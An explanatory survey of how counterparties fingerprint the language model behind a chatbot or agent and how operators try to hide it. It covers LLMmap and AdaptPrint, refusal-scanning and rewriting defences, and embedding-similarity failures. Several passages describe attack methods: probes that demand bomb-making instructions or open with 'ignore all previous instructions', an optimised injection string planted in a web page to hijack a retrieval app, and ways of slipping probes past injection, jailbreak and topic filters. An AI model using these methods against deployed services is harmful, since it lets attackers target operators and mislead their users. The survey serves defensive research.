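# How operators can hide which language model is answering, and how well it works

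## Why an operator would hide its model, and how a counterparty identifies it

Many chatbots and AI agents run on a large language model that another company trained. The operator, who deploys the service, adds instructions and tools to a base model, such as a particular release of Qwen, Claude or GPT, and often does not disclose which release it is. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) lists the usual reasons: operators want to be free to swap and customise models, and they want less exposure to attacks designed for a particular model. The counterparty, the person or agent dealing with the service, can often identify the model from how the service behaves, which is called fingerprinting.

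Suppose a wholesaler sells office chairs through an agent. After a few messages, a buyer's agent works out that the seller's agent runs on a release of Qwen that anyone can download. The buyer sets up a copy, instructs it to sell chairs at a list price of $200, and haggles with it four hundred times. The most effective opening is an offer of $140 with a promise to collect the chairs that week. The buyer's agent then sends that exact message to the real seller. The seller's operator has no record of the rehearsals because they ran on the buyer's copy.

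### What identification is worth

Rehearsal of this kind helps. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a negotiating agent that drafts five candidate moves before each message, plays each one through to the end against a second language model imitating the opponent, and sends the move with the best result. They ran the agent on Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, in two negotiation games and two positions per game. Its average reward was higher than the unaided baseline in all twelve combinations, though only slightly in some.

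Rehearsal helped in those runs even though the imitator was the agent's own model, working from the record of earlier rounds, while the real opponent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using the opponent's model should make the simulation more accurate. Liu and colleagues prove that, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the simulated value of a strategy differs from its true value by at most the sum of the imitator's errors over the opponent's remaining turns. The error at each turn is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that imitator and opponent give to any set of replies. If the opponent has five turns left and the imitator is off by 0.02 at each, the estimate is off by at most 0.10. A copy of the opponent's base model could plausibly achieve errors that small, but the experiment did not include one.

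A copy of the base model also isn't a copy of the whole agent. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) defines a conversational agent as a base model plus a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). The buyer of chairs has the base model but must guess the system prompt, which would contain the seller's lowest acceptable price.

Identifying the model also lets a counterparty write inputs that target it. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) demonstrated this in *LLMmap* on a chat application that they hosted themselves. They identified its model, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct, by asking eight questions through the web interface. On a downloaded copy of the model, they then optimised a near-gibberish string that makes it obey an instruction placed inside the string, and they planted the string in a web page. When the application retrieved the page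 during a search, its answer promoted an invented cryptocurrency. The application received only the eight questions and the finished attack, so an operator would not have seen the trial and error. With a closed model, the attacker can practise on the vendor's paid interface instead, which is also out of the operator's sight.

A milder version of this occurs in commerce. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports systematic, exploitable choice patterns in shopping agents that run on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In its seller experiment, a second model receives each product's share of a buying model's purchases over 200 trials, then rewrites one product's description to appeal to that buyer.

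Knowing which model an opponent uses is worth more when models behave differently in the task at hand. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play five classical games. In Chicken, where each side gains by holding firm unless both do, the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 held firm in 96% of rounds, while the 3- and 30-billion versions never did. An opponent should therefore give way to the 8-billion version and hold firm against the other two. The paper also tested a player that knew its opponent's identity and could field whichever of the ten models had the best record against it. In Stag Hunt, a game of risky cooperation, this player scored 88.1 out of 100, while a learning algorithm that saw only the results of its own rounds scored 78.0. In Colonel Blotto, where all the models spread their forces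 about evenly, the scores were 50.6 and 50.4. The Stag Hunt gap somewhat overstates the value of knowing the opponent, because a third player, which also lacked that information but let a language model choose, scored 87.0, though it cost much more to run.

An agent may also fail to use what it knows. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gave negotiating agents something more directly useful than a model name, a ranked list of the other side's priorities in a car purchase with ten terms. The agents' reasoning showed that they understood the list early and accurately. Yet when only the seller had it, the buyer's average result improved and the seller's got worse, because the seller tended to accommodate the buyer. The agents ran on Qwen3-235B, with a replication on DeepSeek-R1. Both are 2025 models, and stronger ones may do better. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*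 (2026) similarly reports that language-model counterparties frequently fail to exploit a reservation value (the worst terms the other side would accept) even when they know it. The danger in the chair example therefore comes mostly from the overnight search, which requires time and a copy of the model but very little bargaining skill.

### How identification works

LLMmap, released in 2024 and published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, is the standard example. In its threat model, the counterparty can only send text to the service and read the replies. It does not know the system prompt, the sampling settings that control how random the replies are, or whether the application adds retrieved documents or asks the model to reason step by step. It can query the models it suspects, called the candidate pool, as much as it likes, either by downloading them or through a vendor's interface.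 Its goal is to identify the exact model version with as few queries to the service as possible.

To identify the model, a counterparty first chooses probes, the queries it will send. The answers to a good probe differ between models but change little when the operator changes the instructions. Let $LLM_v(q)$ be the reply of version $v$ to query $q$, $s$ the hidden settings around the model, and $d$ the distance between replies. The average of $d(LLM_v(q), LLM_{v'}(q))$ over pairs of different versions should be large, and the average of $d(s(LLM_v(q)), s'(LLM_v(q)))$ over pairs of settings should be small. A request for a romantic poem is a poor probe, as Li and colleagues point out, because one model will write a different poem each time. A question about who won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics doesn't work well either, since most models give much the same answer.

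Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 promising probes and chose eight greedily, each time adding the probe that raised accuracy most. One is a request for instructions to build a bomb. Nearly every model refuses, but the wording of the refusal varies by version and hardly depends on the system prompt. Another is a question about the size of the training dataset, to which models tend to invent characteristic answers. A third is a greeting in a mixture of French and Spanish. Three of the eight open with a command to ignore all previous instructions, which reduces the operator's influence.

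Simply asking the model for its name works badly. Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4, openchat_3.5 claimed to be ChatGPT, and an operator can make a model give any name with one line in the system prompt. But a model that gives a wrong name tends to give the same wrong name again, so the question is still useful as one of the eight.

To collect reference answers, the team simulated 75 applications for each of 42 models, varying the system prompts, sampling settings and frameworks, and sent all eight probes to each application. They trained a classifier on the results. An off-the-shelf embedding model turns each probe and its answer into a vector, and a small neural network of about 8 million parameters takes all eight vectors and outputs the most likely model version. The team tested the classifier on applications whose system prompts and framework templates had not appeared in training.

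The classifier's first guess was right in 95.3% of cases (its top-1 accuracy) with all eight probes, and in about 90% with only the first three. Random guessing among the 42 candidates would be right 2.4% of the time. Accuracy was lowest, at about 85%, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which the classifier confused with another company's fine-tuned version of it.

Those figures assume that the unknown model is on a closed list of candidates. With an open pool it may not be, and new models keep appearing. To handle this, the team trained the network to output a signature instead of a name, with signatures more alike for answers from the same model than for answers from different models. Adding a model then takes a round of probing and a new database entry, with no retraining. Accuracy was 91% for models that the network had seen in training and 81.2% for models added afterwards. It was 81.7% for ten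 further models that had been used neither in training nor in choosing the probes. A separate check for whether a model was missing from the database was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

LLMmap's original figures are no longer a good guide to how well operators can hide a model or how well counterparties can identify it. Li and colleagues retested LLMmap on 27 mostly newer candidates behind 18 system prompts, many of them long and taken from real service-style projects. Its top-1 accuracy was 36.6% when the reference answers came from a single general-purpose prompt, and 57.4% when they came from all the other service prompts and the pool shrank to 12 models. Their own method, AdaptPrint, reached 80.6% and 87.0% under the same two conditions. It asks questions that suit the service's topic, then gives each candidate the first part of the service's answer and compares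 the candidate's continuation with the rest of that answer. It also puts a follow-up question to both the service and the candidates. The reasoning is that a long stretch of the model's own text constrains what comes next more than a hidden system prompt does. Long, realistic system prompts therefore hide a model considerably from LLMmap (2024), but much less from AdaptPrint (2026).

All of this is active fingerprinting, in which the counterparty chooses the queries. In passive fingerprinting, the counterparty only observes outputs or actions that it did not prompt. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) adds the term "blind" for an observer who sees only the effects of an agent's actions on its surroundings. Identifying a model from its conversation and actions works well enough to matter for any agent that negotiates or browses.

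### Where an operator can intervene

A query passes through several stages between its arrival and the reply, and the operator controls most of them:

- The incoming query. The operator can try to recognise probes, and refuse them or answer them falsely.
- The choice of model. It can draw a model at random for each query or conversation, or let several models contribute to one answer. Li and colleagues assume that the model stays the same throughout a short exchange, and random routing breaks that assumption. Fine-tuning also belongs here. When the LLMmap team compared five fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B with the original, a medical one had moved furthest and now introduced itself as a product of OpenAI.
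- The outgoing text. A second model can paraphrase every answer, to remove the habits of wording and layout on which a classifier relies.
- Numerical data returned with the text. Some interfaces return log-probabilities, which record how likely the model found each token it wrote. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) notes that exposed token probabilities give information beyond the text alone, and an operator can withhold them.
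- The number of queries allowed. Since LLMmap reached about 90% with three probes, a limit would have to be very tight to stop it, but it could hurt methods that need dozens.

Network traffic and leaked model names can both reveal the model, and no defense that works on text prevents this. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets to identify the model among ten with 97.7% balanced accuracy. Model names can appear in exposed log files or in the opening handshake between two programs.

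### Why the counterparty must be adaptive

Running an existing fingerprinting tool against a defense is an easy test, but a drop in the tool's accuracy is weak evidence that the defense works. Accuracy nearly always drops, because the tool was trained on undefended answers and now receives altered ones. An adaptive counterparty, which knows which defense is in use, can change its probes, or apply the same defense to its own copies of the candidate models and retrain on their answers.

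Retraining a classifier helps if the defense preserves the differences between models. For example, a rewriting filter that adds the same stock phrase to every answer will confuse the old classifier, but a new one can still learn the differences. A new classifier has little to learn from if the filter turns the answers of all 42 models into nearly the same text. Testing a filter only against the original classifier doesn't show which kind it is.

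New probes are also easy to make. Paraphrasing gets past an operator that blocks known probes word for word, and in LLMmap's defense experiment, switching to other kinds of question recovered most of the lost accuracy. Li and colleagues tested a filter for off-topic queries, which caught 133 of LLMmap's 144 combinations of probe and service but only 3 of the 54 questions that AdaptPrint had fitted to each service's subject. The LLMmap team also retrained its classifier on answers to 30 prompts drawn at random from Stanford Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests such as recommending a movie or naming the health risks of coffee. The classifier needed more queries but still reached about 90% accuracy. An operator can't block such prompts without turning away customers, which is why Pasquini and colleagues in *LLMmap* doubt that any practical defense can fully hide a model and keep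 it useful.

The counterparty also benefits from moving second. The operator has to deploy its defense first, and the counterparty can then study it for as long as it likes. Once the counterparty identifies the model, it keeps the advantage until the operator changes models.

A drop in top-1 accuracy can overstate how well a defense works. A defense that cuts top-1 accuracy among 42 models from 95% to 40% still leaves it at about 17 times the chance level. A counterparty that wants to rehearse also doesn't need its first guess to be right. In the harder of the two retests, AdaptPrint ranked the true model among its top three in 90.3% of cases, and the buyer of chairs could rehearse overnight against all three almost as easily as against one.

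## Blocking answers to recognised probes

An obvious defence is to refuse questions that only someone fingerprinting the service would ask. Pasquini and colleagues tested this kind of defence against their own tool, LLMmap, in conditions that favour the operator, who knows in advance which probes the counterparty will send. They still saw little point in a list of forbidden questions, because a counterparty blocked from asking how to build a bomb can ask how to kill a person instead, and the wording of the model's refusal will be just as revealing. They therefore scanned the answers rather than the questions.

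### Replacing the answers that identify the model

The scan flags any answer that names the model or its vendor, such as Phi or Google, or that matches a dictionary of stock refusals, such as "I cannot provide". The team chose these two kinds of answer because the probes that elicit them had worked best in its tests, and because they are the easiest to detect reliably. The scan targets three of LLMmap's eight standard probes: those asking who created the model, which model it is, and how to build a bomb. It can also catch others, for instance if an answer about training data names the vendor.

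The operator then replaces each flagged answer. In one version of the defense, the replacement was always the sentence "I cannot answer that." In the other, the operator drew a model at random from the paper's list of 42 and sent that model's answer. Unflagged answers still came from the usual model.

The defense cut LLMmap's accuracy, normally about 95%, by more than half. Answers from a random model lowered it more than the fixed sentence did, which Pasquini and colleagues attribute to those answers actively misleading the classifier. LLMmap's classifier combines the evidence from all eight answers. The fixed sentence is the same whichever model is behind it, so it mostly removes evidence. But if the randomly chosen model is a Gemma model and its answer mentions Google, the classifier receives evidence for Gemma. Three flagged probes can supply evidence for three different wrong models,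 all of which the genuine answers have to outweigh.

The paper reports no retraining of the classifier on defended answers, so this was an easy test. A counterparty that knew about the scan could train a classifier to ignore the spoiled probes. It could also detect that the operator was substituting random models by asking several times who created the model and getting several different companies. Even the fixed sentence reveals that the original answer contained a name or a refusal, so a borderline request can separate models that refuse from models that comply.

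The scan also affects customers. A service that runs on Gemma and suppresses every mention of Google can't explain how to share a Google document, and one that runs on Phi and suppresses that name will have trouble discussing the Greek letter. Replacing refusals with a random model's answers is worse, because that model may answer requests that the operator's own model declined. Blocking more of the eight probes would do more harm. Two of them ask whether climate change is a pressing issue and whether 9/11 was real, so blocking them would mean refusing plain factual questions.

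### Probes that look like customers' questions

The counterparty replaced the identity questions and harmful requests with other kinds of probe, which restored its accuracy to roughly the level achieved against an undefended service. The operator could extend the scan to the new probes, but the counterparty could then switch again.

Pasquini and colleagues also tested questions with no diagnostic purpose. They drew three sets of 30 prompts at random from the 52,000 in Stanford Alpaca. One set includes requests for five popular news websites and the area of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 cm. Another includes requests for riddles about animals and a packing list for a camping trip. The retrained classifier reached about 90% accuracy with these everyday prompts. The team also ran its greedy search on one of the sets to pick the eight most useful prompts, which included "Is the number 12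 prime?" These eight did respectably on their own, though not as well as the standard eight.

No filter can stop such probes without stopping customers too. Let $D$ be the distribution of customers' questions, and let $r(q)$ be the probability that the filter refuses question $q$. If the counterparty draws its probes from $D$, the filter refuses a probe with probability

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim D}[r(q)],$$

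which is also the share of customers' questions that it refuses. A filter that stops nine probes in ten therefore turns away nine customers in ten, however cleverly the operator designs $r$. A blocklist doesn't help either, because the counterparty can draw a fresh set of questions each time and train a classifier for it. The argument does assume that the filter judges each question separately. An operator that looks at whole accounts might notice thirty unrelated questions in a row.

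Filtering works much better on probes that no customer would type. Some methods of proving who owns a model use strings generated by an optimisation program, which mix fragments of several alphabets. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes a filter that detects these strings by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a small language model. An operator can refuse to answer them with little effect on other users.

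The Alpaca prompts also have a weakness, since they resemble normal traffic only on a service that answers questions about anything. The agent selling office chairs has no reason to discuss news websites or riddles, so its operator can refuse both without losing a sale. To probe a specialised service, the counterparty needs prompts that resemble that service's normal traffic.

### On-topic probes

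AdaptPrint, the 2026 method, generates such probes for each service. Li and colleagues tell a second language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, what the service is about and ask it to write one realistic request. The request should contain three to five concrete details, at least one of which makes the best answer non-obvious. It should also call for practical judgement, such as choosing between options. It mustn't ask which model is answering or be a stock question that most competent assistants would answer the same way.

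For a shopping assistant, this produced a message from someone choosing between two espresso machines for $3,000 or more. The writer has low kitchen cabinets, a partner who likes experimental shots, and less than ten minutes for the machine to heat up in the morning. Any good answer has to address the same few tradeoffs, so one model's answers should vary little between attempts. Models still differ from one another in what they recommend and how they word it.

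AdaptPrint then uses the service's answer in three comparisons. In direct probing, every candidate model gets the same question under a neutral system prompt, and AdaptPrint compares its answer with the service's. In continuation probing, AdaptPrint cuts the service's answer at three points in its middle half where a small local model can easily predict the next words. Each candidate gets the text up to the cut, with a note presenting it as the candidate's own earlier answer, interrupted by network trouble, and has to continue it. The two closest matches out of three count towards the score. In follow-up probing, Gemini writes a further question about something in the answer, and the service and the candidates reply to it with the earlier exchange in their context.

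AdaptPrint scores each pair of texts half on similarity of meaning and half on the share of short word sequences they have in common. Its first guess is the candidate with the highest total score.

Li and colleagues tested the idea behind the anchoring on four small Llama and Qwen models. They collected 50 answers from each model and measured the probability that each of the four models assigned to them. Each model generally assigned the highest probability to its own answers. If a candidate is the hidden model, it should therefore continue the hidden model's text more faithfully than the other candidates.

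In a test of 12 target models, each tested with 18 prompt configurations, AdaptPrint's top-1 accuracy was 80.6% and LLMmap's was 36.6%. Random guessing among the 27 candidates would score 3.7%. The best older method, ZeroPrint, reached 48.1%. It uses coding questions to measure how a model's output responds to small changes in its input. Model Equality Testing (MET), a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same model, reached 7.5%, partly because it often gave many candidates the same score.

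The choice of questions explains part of AdaptPrint's lead. Direct probing alone, without continuations or follow-ups, reached 61.6%, well above ZeroPrint. The other two comparisons added the remaining 19 points. When the team replaced a tailored question with one from a public set of coding problems, accuracy fell substantially.

The gap between the two methods narrows when the counterparty is better prepared. In the easier of the two retests, with reference answers from the other service prompts and only 12 candidates, ZeroPrint reached 78.2%, compared with 87.0% for AdaptPrint. An operator whose service answers coding questions is therefore not safe from the older method if the counterparty can guess roughly what kind of system prompt the service uses.

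The operator sees only six messages in the full procedure, three opening questions and a follow-up to each, and all of them are on topic. All the work with the candidates happens elsewhere, at an average cost of about $0.044 per target. With one opening question, accuracy was between 56.0% and 65.7%, depending on the question. Li and colleagues also tried AdaptPrint on a public Python chatbot on the platform Poe, which discloses that it runs on GPT-4o-mini, and identified the model with two messages.

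### What existing filters catch

Many services already screen incoming messages for safety and relevance. Li and colleagues ran each method's questions through three such filters. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 screens for prompt injection, which is text meant to override the operator's instructions. The other two, from OpenAI's Guardrails package, screen for jailbreak attempts (efforts to get around a model's safety training) and off-topic requests.

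| Questions rejected | LLMmap | MET | ZeroPrint | AdaptPrint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 3 of 8 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 48 |
| Jailbreak | 4 of 8 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 48 |
| Off-topic | 133 of 144 | 399 of 450 | 112 of 180 | 3 of 54 |

The off-topic row has larger totals because a question can be on topic for one service and off topic for another. The team tested every fixed question of the three older methods against all 18 service prompts. For AdaptPrint, it tested three questions per prompt, each only against the prompt it was tailored to.

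The topic filter is by far the most useful of the three. It rejected 92% of LLMmap's questions, 89% of MET's and 62% of ZeroPrint's. An operator with a narrow service can use one with little disruption to its customers, and it stops a counterparty that relies on a ready-made tool. It does almost nothing against questions the counterparty has written for the service.

These general filters, however, were not designed to detect fingerprinting. AdaptPrint's questions have a recognisable style. Each tells a self-contained story with several details and a conflict between preferences, so a filter trained on examples might catch many of them. As before, the difficulty is that some customers write like that too. The counterparty could also change the style by editing the instructions to Gemini.

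The table counts only rejected questions and doesn't show how accurate each method is behind a filter. Li and colleagues also ran a harmful-content check on the services' answers. It flagged about 1% of the answers to AdaptPrint's questions, mostly on medical and fitness services. They did not test AdaptPrint against an operator that alters its answers.

One AdaptPrint result suggests that altering answers might partly work. AdaptPrint's measure of shared word sequences penalises extra text, so the method did worst on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which often writes much longer answers than the other models. A measure that allows for length identified MiMo in 13 of 18 cases, but applying it to every model cut overall accuracy to 32.4%. An operator might create a similar mismatch by telling its model to write at unusual length. The counterparty could respond by giving the candidates the same instruction.

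### Whether hiding a model means changing what it does

Pasquini and colleagues doubt that any practical defense can fully hide a useful model. They base this doubt on a comparison with operating systems, which an attacker can identify over a network from details such as the order of flags in a packet header. If every vendor adopted the same order, the machines would communicate as well as before and the fingerprint would disappear. A language model's fingerprint, by contrast, consists of the answers that the customer wants.

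Ordinary answers carry the fingerprint. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on replies from five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given a single new reply to an everyday prompt, it identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On four smaller open models, accuracy was 96.3%, falling only to 93.0% when the prompt demanded at most 100 words and to 91.4% when it demanded plain text without formatting. *Invisible Traces* (2025) also found that outputs on generic prompts reveal the underlying model.

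Removing the fingerprint would not necessarily make the model less useful. Two models might recommend the same espresso machine for the same reasons, but in wording that identifies each model. If the answers differ only in wording, an operator could in principle remove the difference without the customer losing anything.

Some of a model's fingerprint comes from incidental differences in training, such as the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. For *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three models of the same size on the same data, changing only the seed. The models had nearly identical benchmark scores, but a classifier could still identify which one had written a text 46.1% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%. This is a weak signal compared with the 85.0% that the same kind of classifier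 reached on six public models with different training data, where guessing would give 16.7%. The three models were also raw models that continue web text, not chat assistants, so the result shows that incidental differences exist but not how large they are in a deployed service.

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, made small models pass for larger ones of the same family by lightly fine-tuning them, which left benchmark scores almost unchanged. Against LLMmap, the method largely failed when the two models came from different families.

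Pasquini and colleagues ran a preliminary test of the link between fingerprint and function, using the five fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged each version's LLMmap signature over 25 application set-ups and measured its distance from the original's. The closest version was one whose makers had removed its refusals. A user making a forbidden request would notice that change at once, but it affects few of the probes. The medical version was furthest from the original. It named OpenAI as its maker and worded its refusal to explain bomb-making differently.

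The team takes this as evidence that broad changes to what a model does change its fingerprint most. But a doctor using the medical version would hardly care about either of the changes they describe. The team didn't measure how useful the five versions were, so we can't conclude from the experiment that fingerprint and usefulness change together. Fine-tuning also doesn't reliably hide the original model. Li and colleagues ran AdaptPrint on two other fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model, one of them medical, and its first guess was the original model in 8 of 12 tests.

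A more direct test of the argument is to change the wording of the answers while keeping their meaning. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, did this with eight models from different families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1. Their classifier identified 81.4% of the original answers, where guessing would give 12.5%. They then had a language model paraphrase every answer, cut words from the beginning and end, and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. Accuracy fell to 55.9%. So a good part of the fingerprint was in wording and layout, which an operator can change while still giving the customer the same advice. The remaining accuracy may partly reflect differences in the content of the models' answers, which are harder to remove without changing the advice.

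The fingerprint is also weaker when the task leaves the model less freedom. Modarres and colleagues trained the classifier on other sets of prompts and tested it by type of task. It was right for 95.3% of answers to requests for argument or advice, but only 35.9% for requests to rewrite a given text and 39.4% for requests to combine several sources. Each type had only 40 prompts, but the gap is large. A chair seller's agent that replies with a price and a delivery date should therefore reveal much less per message than one that discusses which chair suits a bad back. An operator can use this by limiting its agent to short, fixed kinds of reply. But if the agent will give advice at all, the counterparty can ask for some, and AdaptPrint's instructions tell Gemini to ask that kind of question.

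## Rewriting answers with a second model

A rewriting filter uses a second model to paraphrase every answer before it goes out, whether the question came from a customer or from someone fingerprinting the service. Unlike a filter that blocks probes, it doesn't have to detect them, which is hard when they are on-topic.

In *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025) built such a filter at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and tested it against LLMmap.

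### The Oak Ridge filter

The team chose nine small open models that LLMmap could identify reliably. They had between 1.5 and 10.7 billion parameters and included three releases of Mistral 7B, two Gemma models and SOLAR 10.7B. In 20 runs per model without a defense, LLMmap identified eight models correctly every time and the ninth, SmolLM2, 18 times.

With the filter on, the hidden model answers LLMmap's probe as usual. The filter then passes the probe and the answer to a second model, with an instruction to reword the answer to disguise which model wrote it. LLMmap receives only the reworded text. The second model is drawn at random from the other eight models for each LLMmap run.

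The team wrote seven versions of the instruction and tried each one 20 times on every model, or 180 times in all. To compare them, it needed a measure of how much an answer had changed, since a filter that replaced every answer with nonsense would also defeat LLMmap. It used cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two texts' embedding vectors, which is close to 1 when the embedding model treats the texts as alike. With $s$ for the average similarity between original and rewritten answers, and $a$ for LLMmap's accuracy, the score of an instruction was

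$$\tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a).$$

| Instruction to the rewriter | Hidden model identified | Rewriter identified | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Long list of rules, with misleading substitutes for removed details | 31.1% | 17.2% | 0.968 | 0.828 |
| 2. Revise only where necessary | 47.4% | 15.2% | 0.968 | 0.747 |
| 3. Anonymise, rewording lightly | 36.6% | 18.8% | 0.944 | 0.789 |
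| 4. Remove identifying details, keep the style | 36.6% | 17.2% | 0.955 | 0.794 |
| 5. Edit only what is specific to the model | 30.5% | 20.0% | 0.960 | 0.828 |
| 6. Disguise the answer as part of a "red-teaming simulation" | 24.4% | 17.2% | 0.956 | 0.856 |
| 7. One-line request to reword | 31.1% | 17.7% | 0.958 | 0.824 |

The sixth instruction did best. With a suitable instruction, LLMmap's accuracy fell from 90–100% to between 5% and 45%, depending on the hidden model, and SOLAR was the hardest to hide. The long list of rules did no better than the one-line request. Similarity hardly varied between instructions, so it could change the score by only 0.012, while differences in identification changed it by up to 0.115. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on how well each instruction hid the model from LLMmap.

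Some of the drop probably comes from removing identifying details rather than from paraphrasing. Several of LLMmap's probes elicit the name of a model or vendor, and most of the instructions tell the rewriter to remove such details. The first instruction also asks for plausible false ones in their place. Replacing such answers had already cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half in Pasquini and colleagues' own experiment. The Oak Ridge test doesn't separate this effect from the effect of rewording ordinary answers.

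The filter also adds its own fingerprint, since LLMmap named the rewriter in 15–20% of runs. An operator may not mind if the counterparty prepares against the wrong model, but Kurian and colleagues warn that a pattern may emerge over many tests. With the sixth instruction, LLMmap named the hidden model in 24.4% of runs and the rewriter in 17.2%. Eight models took turns as the rewriter, so each was named in that role in only about 2% of runs. Unless the remaining wrong guesses cluster on one model, a counterparty that repeats the test 20 times will usually see the true model named most often. Repeating the test doesn't work for the best-hidden models, which LLMmap identified in only about one run in twenty.

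### Probes chosen by trial and error

The same paper also tries to improve the attack. The team had Llama 3.3 70B write 50 questions on topics such as a model's training data, its technical skills and its opinions on controversial subjects. They asked the nine models these questions under 75 random combinations of sampling settings, which produced about 33,000 answers. A reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, then built sets of questions, adding one question at a time. After each attempt, the system trained a fresh LLMmap classifier on the chosen set and rewarded the agent for high accuracy and for using few questions.

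The three questions the agent chose identified the model in 169 of 180 attempts (93.9%), compared with 148 (82.2%) for three questions drawn at random from the same pool. SmolLM2 accounts for 8 of the 21 extra successes, and on the larger Gemma model the random questions did slightly better. The task was also easier than LLMmap's original one, with nine candidates instead of 42 and no variation in system prompts, so 93.9% isn't clearly better than the 90% that LLMmap reached with its first three probes. The random questions' success rate is more worrying for an operator, because if almost any three questions from a pool identify the model four times in five, blocking the best ones achieves little.

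When the learned questions were tested on filtered answers, the classifier misidentified each model 5 to 15 times. If each model again had 20 attempts, the classifier was still right 25–75% of the time. This suggests that filtering protects less well against the learned questions than against LLMmap's standard probes, although the classifier had only nine models to choose from in this test.

The agent had learned which questions to ask from unfiltered answers. A counterparty could repeat the search with a rewriting filter, and the agent would then favour questions whose answers stay distinctive after rewriting.

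### What a similarity score misses

An average similarity of 0.956 sounds as if the answers had kept their meaning. Kurian and colleagues treat it that way, though they acknowledge that the exact wording is lost. But an embedding reflects the topic and vocabulary of a text much more than the truth of its claims. Suppose the agent selling office chairs writes this offer:

> We can supply 40 chairs at $165 each, delivered by 12 March. You may return unused chairs within 30 days for a full refund.

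The rewriter turns it into:

> We can provide 40 chairs at $156 each, delivered by 12 March. You may return unused chairs for a full refund.

The second offer swaps two digits, which costs the seller $360 on the order, and omits the time limit on returns. Both texts offer the same quantity of the same goods by the same date, in much the same words, so an embedding model would very probably rate them as similar. The filter would pass the second offer, and the buyer could accept it.

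Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested how often such changes get past a check in a working agent system. The check raises an alarm when the similarity between an instruction and its rewritten version falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that broke the meaning of the original. All scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, so none raised an alarm. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", for patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.9608. That is slightly higher than the average for the best Oak Ridge instruction, although the two figures may come from different embedding models.

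A stricter threshold would not have helped, because the 15 faithful rewrites in the test scored between 0.869 and 0.993, within the range of the broken ones. Changing one word can reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase changes most of the words. Changed quantities were among the hardest errors to detect. In the second of two test collections, a faithful rewrite scored higher than one with a changed quantity only 6.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weakening "must" to "should" was about as hard to detect. These are small collections from one project, but a rewriting filter must not alter prices or obligations.

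Other embedding models behave similarly. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports similarity scores of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 between "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" on three of them. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which negating one of two nearly identical long sentences about research funding raises their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that semantic similarity is usually defined mainly by shared topic, without accounting for negation. Some embedding models do better. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine configurations ranked the paraphrase higher 79–90% of the time. But using one of these two in the check, with realistic rewrites, gave results no better than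 chance.

The Oak Ridge team tried using a third model to judge whether the rewritten answer was consistent with the original. Its scores were erratic, it slowed the system down, and the team concluded that it added little beyond cosine similarity. But the team had no set of deliberately corrupted answers like Frias's, on which a judge might have been more useful.

An operator can protect the terms of an offer more simply by having a program compare the numbers, dates and names in the two versions. This would catch both the $156 and the missing 30 days, but not a change from "must" to "should". A safer design uses a fixed template for the offer and lets the rewriter handle only the conversation around it.

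### Retraining on rewritten answers

The other weakness of the Oak Ridge test is that the team did not retrain LLMmap on filtered answers, as an adaptive counterparty would.

Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, measured how much difference this makes. Seven models wrote passages about companies' financial risks, and other models rewrote the passages in four ways: paraphrasing them, translating them into a second language and back, imitating the style of human-written company filings, and trying to make the source harder to identify from its style. The last is closest to the Oak Ridge filter. Guessing at random among the seven models would be right 14.3% of the time.

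A classifier trained only on the original passages identified 51.0% of the paraphrases. After training on examples of the rewrites, the same type of classifier identified 99.8%. For the rewrites meant to defeat identification, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 99.6%. Back-translation had barely any effect even on the classifier trained only on the original passages, which still identified 96.3%.

The counterparty may not know what instruction the operator gave its rewriter. Armstrong tested a version of this problem by leaving each kind of rewrite out of the training data in turn. Accuracy on the omitted kind was 83.4% when it was imitated filings and above 99% for each of the other three. Training on three kinds of rewrite therefore carried over to the one left out, at least among these four kinds.

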